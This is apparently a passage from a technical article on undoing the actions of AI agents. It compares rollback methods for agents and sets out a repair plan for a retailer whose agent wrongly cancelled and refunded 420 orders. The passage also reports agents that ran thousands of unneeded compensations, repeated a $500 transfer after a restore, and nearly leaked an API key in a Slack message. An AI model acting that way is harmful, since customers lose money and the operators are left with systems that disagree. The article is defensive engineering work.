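In simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, RAC succeeded in 97% and 100% of runs, SagaLLM in 97% and 98%, and the ordinary agent in 82% and 90%. A run could also count as a success if the agent left things as they were and handed the customer to a human. That is why SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of the telecoms runs but completed the task in only 2%. RAC completed the task in 99%, but used 76% more tokens, the units of text by which model use is billed.

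These tests mostly involved failures mentioned in the instructions. The researchers added three problems with surprises and ran each method on each of them three times.

| Problem | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down for a while | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
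| The last of three flight bookings fails, and the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is the only one of the three that clearly requires undoing completed work. RAC did best on it, but with only three runs the lead could easily be luck. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, all four methods failed every time. With Gemini, RAC averaged 15 compensations per run, although each run had only two flights to cancel. The agent may have kept rebooking flights after each rollback.

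SagaLLM's replanning caused more trouble. On the second problem, with no limit set, it went through ten rounds of planning and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. With real bookings, each compensation could have incurred a fee, so any automatic rollback needs a limit on how many compensations it may run.

#### Cloudflare Workflows

A programmer using Cloudflare Workflows can attach a rollback function to each step, such as a refund for a charge. These functions run only if the whole program is about to fail. They run in the reverse of the order in which the steps started, because steps that run at the same time may finish in a different order.

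The rollback includes the failed step if that step has an undo function, because a step can take effect before it fails. For example, a payment company might charge a card and then lose its connection before returning the charge number. RAC's published algorithm rolls back completed actions, so it could miss a charge like this.

Writing a correct function for such cases is hard, as the article's own sample code shows. The code moves money from bank A to bank B. If the debit at bank A fails, the rollback function credits the account without checking whether the money left, so the customer could gain $100. If the credit at bank B fails without returning a result, that step's rollback function does nothing. The software then returns the money to bank A, even if bank B did receive it. In both cases, the function should first check with the bank whether the transaction went through.

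Perera and colleagues argue that developers can't write recovery code for agents because they would have to anticipate every path an agent might take. This is less of a problem if each tool has its own undo, whatever path the agent takes. Restate, another system that runs long tasks, gives a travel example in its documentation page *Rollback on Failures*. The model decides which tools to call, and each tool adds its own cancellation to a list just before it makes a booking. If the task fails, the program runs the cancellations in reverse order. The list can therefore include a cancellation for a booking that never went through, so Restate advises developers to write cancellations that work even if the booking doesn't exist and are safe to repeat.

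For a tool that moves money, the best choice is a compensating action that a programmer has written and tested. A model can help the programmer draft it.

### Checking the whole task before releasing it

Some actions never need a compensation if software holds them back long enough. *Cordon* describes software that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. File edits go into a shadow copy that only the agent can read, and messages and requests to outside services wait in an outbox. When the task ends, the software checks everything together, then either applies the edits and releases what is in the outbox or discards it all.

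In the paper's main example, an agent investigates a failure by reading logs that contain an API key, a password that programs use. It writes a summary and prepares a Slack message for the team. The agent needs to read the logs and tell the team, but doing both could expose the key. Because the software records that the message came from the logs, it can stop the message before it is sent.

The researchers built 45 risky tasks, and an ordinary agent completed the harmful action in all of them. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. *Cordon*'s software stopped all 45, but the researchers designed both the tasks and the rules, so the software may do less well on risks they didn't think of.

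In 15 separate rollback trials, *Cordon*'s software discarded the agent's changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly every time. Git's restore command took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, and none of its 15 continuations worked. The full recovery, including the failed step and the check afterwards, took 179 milliseconds with *Cordon*'s software and 100 with Git, but timing differences this small hardly matter to an operator.

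These times are for uncommitted local changes. Once the software has sent a request to an outside service, it can't guarantee a rollback. It keeps a record for whoever has to compensate, and after a crash it doesn't resend the request unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

The retailer could have used the outbox for its events, refunds and emails. But the prototype's shadow copy covers files, so the shared order database would have needed its own staging. The final check might also have approved everything, because each refund was within the agent's permissions and followed from the rule in its memory. A limit on the number of refunds would have worked better, like the one *Cordon*'s software has for deletions.

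Staging is also awkward when the agent needs the result of a staged action before it can continue. For example, an agent can't tell a customer their booking number while the booking is still in the outbox.

### Restoring the agent can repeat its actions

After a crash, software often restores an agent to a checkpoint and lets it try again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that this can repeat actions in the outside world. In their example, an agent transfers $500 and then crashes. The restored agent has no memory of the transfer, so it makes another one with a new reference number. The bank has no reason to connect the two, so the recipient gets $1,000.

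In tests with simulated services, all 10 trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate action, compared with none of the 10 trials that didn't. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems with every one.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions. After a restore, another language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent would get the earlier result. If it differed, for example because a payment was going to someone else, the software would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. They have not built this yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. Where a service accepts idempotency keys, a fixed key supplied by the tool's ordinary code is a simpler protection.

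Some systems save more than the agent's context. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of checkpoint security, reports that AgentRewind also saves the agent's computing environment. But such a copy doesn't include the customer's bank account, so the retailer should run its repair with an ordinary program instead of restarting the agent.

### A combined plan for the retailer

Suppose the agent ran from 10:00 to 10:40 on Thursday 14 May, and staff found the mistake at 13:40. An incident lead keeps the master list of orders and assigns each step to one person.

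| When | Step | Owner | Complete when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 14 May, 13:40 | Stop the agent, withdraw its credentials, and copy its memory and logs | On-call engineer | No new calls appear under the agent's account |
| 13:45 | Pause the warehouse's consumers | Warehouse systems manager | The warehouse's list of cancelled orders stops growing |
| 13:50 | Set the live threshold to 15 days and correct the agent's memory | On-call engineer | Every program that reads the threshold gets 15 days |
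| 13:55 | List the wrong cancellations from the recorded delays | Data analyst | The list has 420 orders, and a colleague has checked a sample |
| 14:00 | Cancel the 60 open refunds | Payments manager | All 60 have the status "canceled" |
| 14:15 | Remove the 120 waiting events, and find out which goods have gone | Warehouse systems manager | The warehouse has named the 40 orders |
| 14:45 | Put the other 380 orders on hold | Database administrator | Each order is on hold or has a reviewer |
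| 15:15 | Publish corrections that reserve the goods, then resume the consumers | Warehouse systems manager | The warehouse confirms 380 reservations |
| 16:00 | Write to the 420 customers | Customer service manager | Each email has arrived or is on a list for a phone call |
| Until Fri 29 May | Charge customers who ask to pay again, and release paid orders | Payments manager | Every released order has one payment |
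| Mon 1 June | Close the orders without a reply and compare all the systems | Incident lead | Nobody has an unexplained difference |

The warehouse and the refunds come early because there is limited time to stop them. Every minute the warehouse keeps reading, it turns more of the 120 events into cancellations, and the processor may stop accepting refund cancellations at any time. Four employees can cancel the 60 refunds in 15 minutes.

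The emails have to wait until 16:00 because the text depends on both the refund and the goods.

In the database repair, the conditional update now writes "on hold" instead of the old status, which stays in the repair list. For order 3172, the hold is version 9 of the row. If the customer pays, version 10 sets the status to "awaiting stock", and a second event signals the warehouse to go ahead. The warehouse's program has to handle the new "on hold" status, so its developers should test that with one order first.

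The agent can return to work before 29 May if the retailer limits how many orders the agent may cancel and blocks its access to the 420 orders. Otherwise, the agent could cancel an order that is on hold and now 16 days late while the customer is deciding.

#### The result

Suppose all 60 customers whose refunds were stopped by staff want their orders. Suppose also that the 40 customers whose goods are gone all have settled refunds and choose not to wait for new stock. The remaining 320 customers have settled refunds and goods still in the warehouse. Of these, 240 pay again and 80 decline.

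| Customers | Orders | Final status | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stopped the refund | 60 | Reinstated | $4,800 recovered by cancellation |
| Paid again | 240 | Reinstated | $19,200 recovered by new charges |
| Declined | 80 | Cancelled | $6,400 stays refunded |
| Goods gone | 40 | Cancelled | $3,200 stays refunded |
| Total | 420 | 300 reinstated, 120 cancelled | $24,000 recovered, $9,600 stays refunded |

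The $9,600 is not all a loss, because the retailer still has the goods for 80 of those orders and has sold the goods for the other 40. It does lose $864 in processing fees on the settled refunds, and it may also have lost some customers for good.

#### Why restoring each system separately would go wrong

If each team restored only its own system, every team could report success and the retailer would still be in trouble.

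| Team | What it restores | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Database | All 420 orders return to their old status | 120 orders are active that should stay cancelled |
| Warehouse | It reserves and ships the 380 orders it has goods for | 320 customers have both the goods and their refund, worth $25,600 |
| Payments | It charges all 360 customers with settled refunds | 120 customers pay $9,600 in total for orders they don't want or can't have |
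| Customer service | It tells 420 customers that their orders are back | 40 of them wait for goods that somebody else has bought |

The warehouse and payments errors don't cancel each other out. If both teams finished, the 240 customers who wanted to pay again would have the right result, though nobody would have asked them first. The 80 who didn't would each receive an unwanted parcel and an $80 charge, which some would dispute with their banks.

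Restoring every system exactly would return the retailer to 09:59 on 14 May, but its customers and other buyers have made decisions since then. The plan has to produce a state in which the order, the goods, the money and the last message agree for each customer, even if that state has never existed.

### When a compensation fails

Compensations can fail too. RAC stops the rollback when one fails and reports the error. Cloudflare Workflows retries a failed compensation as many times as the programmer has specified and, if it still fails, doesn't run the remaining ones. Kavitha and colleagues show the kind of code that programmers previously had to write, which alerts an employee to a failed compensation and continues with the rest.

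Stopping makes sense if the remaining steps depend on the one that failed, but the 240 customers' orders don't depend on each other. If the program stopped when the fiftieth card was declined, 190 customers who had agreed to pay would wait for no reason. The retailer should treat each order as its own saga, so that a failure stops only the remaining steps for that order.

What staff do next depends on what failed:

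- **The bank declines the charge.** The order stays on hold, and the customer can try another card until 29 May.
- **Nobody knows whether the charge went through.** Staff look it up by order number before they try again.
- **The correction email bounces.** An employee phones the customer. The rule that no reply means "leave it cancelled" applies only to customers who received the question.
- **The customer pays, but the goods turn out to be damaged.** The retailer offers new stock or another refund, and pays another processing fee.

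Each failed case needs an owner and a date for the next attempt. The incident lead should decide in advance when to stop trying. If an employee has spent an hour on an $80 order, it may be cheaper to let the customer keep both the goods and the refund.

### Checking that the systems agree

The repair program's own log is weak evidence that a repair worked, because the program may have recorded a success that another system never saw. Staff should get fresh lists from the order database, the warehouse and the payment processor and combine them in one table. It should contain all 600 orders, including the 180 correct cancellations. In PostgreSQL, this query would then find the orders that don't match:

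```sql
SELECT order_id
FROM repair_check
WHERE warehouse_status IS DISTINCT FROM order_status
   OR net_paid IS DISTINCT FROM
      CASE WHEN order_status = 'cancelled' THEN 0 ELSE 80 END;
```

The column `net_paid` is everything the customer has paid minus all refunds. It should be $0 for a cancelled order and $80 for any other. `IS DISTINCT FROM` also reports an order that is missing from one of the lists, which the ordinary "not equal" sign would skip.

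The totals are worth checking too. Of the 600 orders, 300 should be active and 300 cancelled. The agent refunded $48,000 and staff recovered $24,000, so customers should still have $24,000, or $80 for each cancelled order. But correct totals aren't enough, because the total would also be right if the program had charged one customer twice and skipped another.

Some differences appear only because the lists come from slightly different times, and these disappear without any repair. Staff can rerun the query after a few minutes and investigate any that remain.

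A few checks need more than this table. Each of the 240 new charges should match a customer's request to pay again. The last email to each customer should match the order's final status. The employees' later edits, such as new delivery addresses, should still be there. Staff should also repeat the test of the agent's memory.

### Rehearsing the plan

The retailer can rehearse with a dozen invented orders in a test system. The orders should cover the difficult combinations, such as an edited row with a settled refund, or a pending refund for goods that have already shipped. One team introduces the mistake, and another has to find and repair it without being told which orders are wrong.

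The rehearsal should include failures. Testers could stop the repair program after it charges a card but before it saves the result, then restart it and count the charges. They could also edit an order while the repair is running. Perera and colleagues' flight problem is easy to copy by making the last of three steps fail every time and checking whether the effects of the first two have been undone.

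Staff should time each step and compare it with the deadline. If it takes 50 minutes to find someone allowed to cancel refunds, the 60 open refunds may have settled by then. The retailer could give two more people that permission and make sure one of them works on Saturdays.

A payment processor's test system may not reproduce real delays, such as how long a refund can still be cancelled. An employee can check this by refunding small real purchases and trying to cancel the refunds at different times. The team should repeat the rehearsal whenever the agent gets a new tool, because the plan won't include a compensating action for that tool until somebody writes one.
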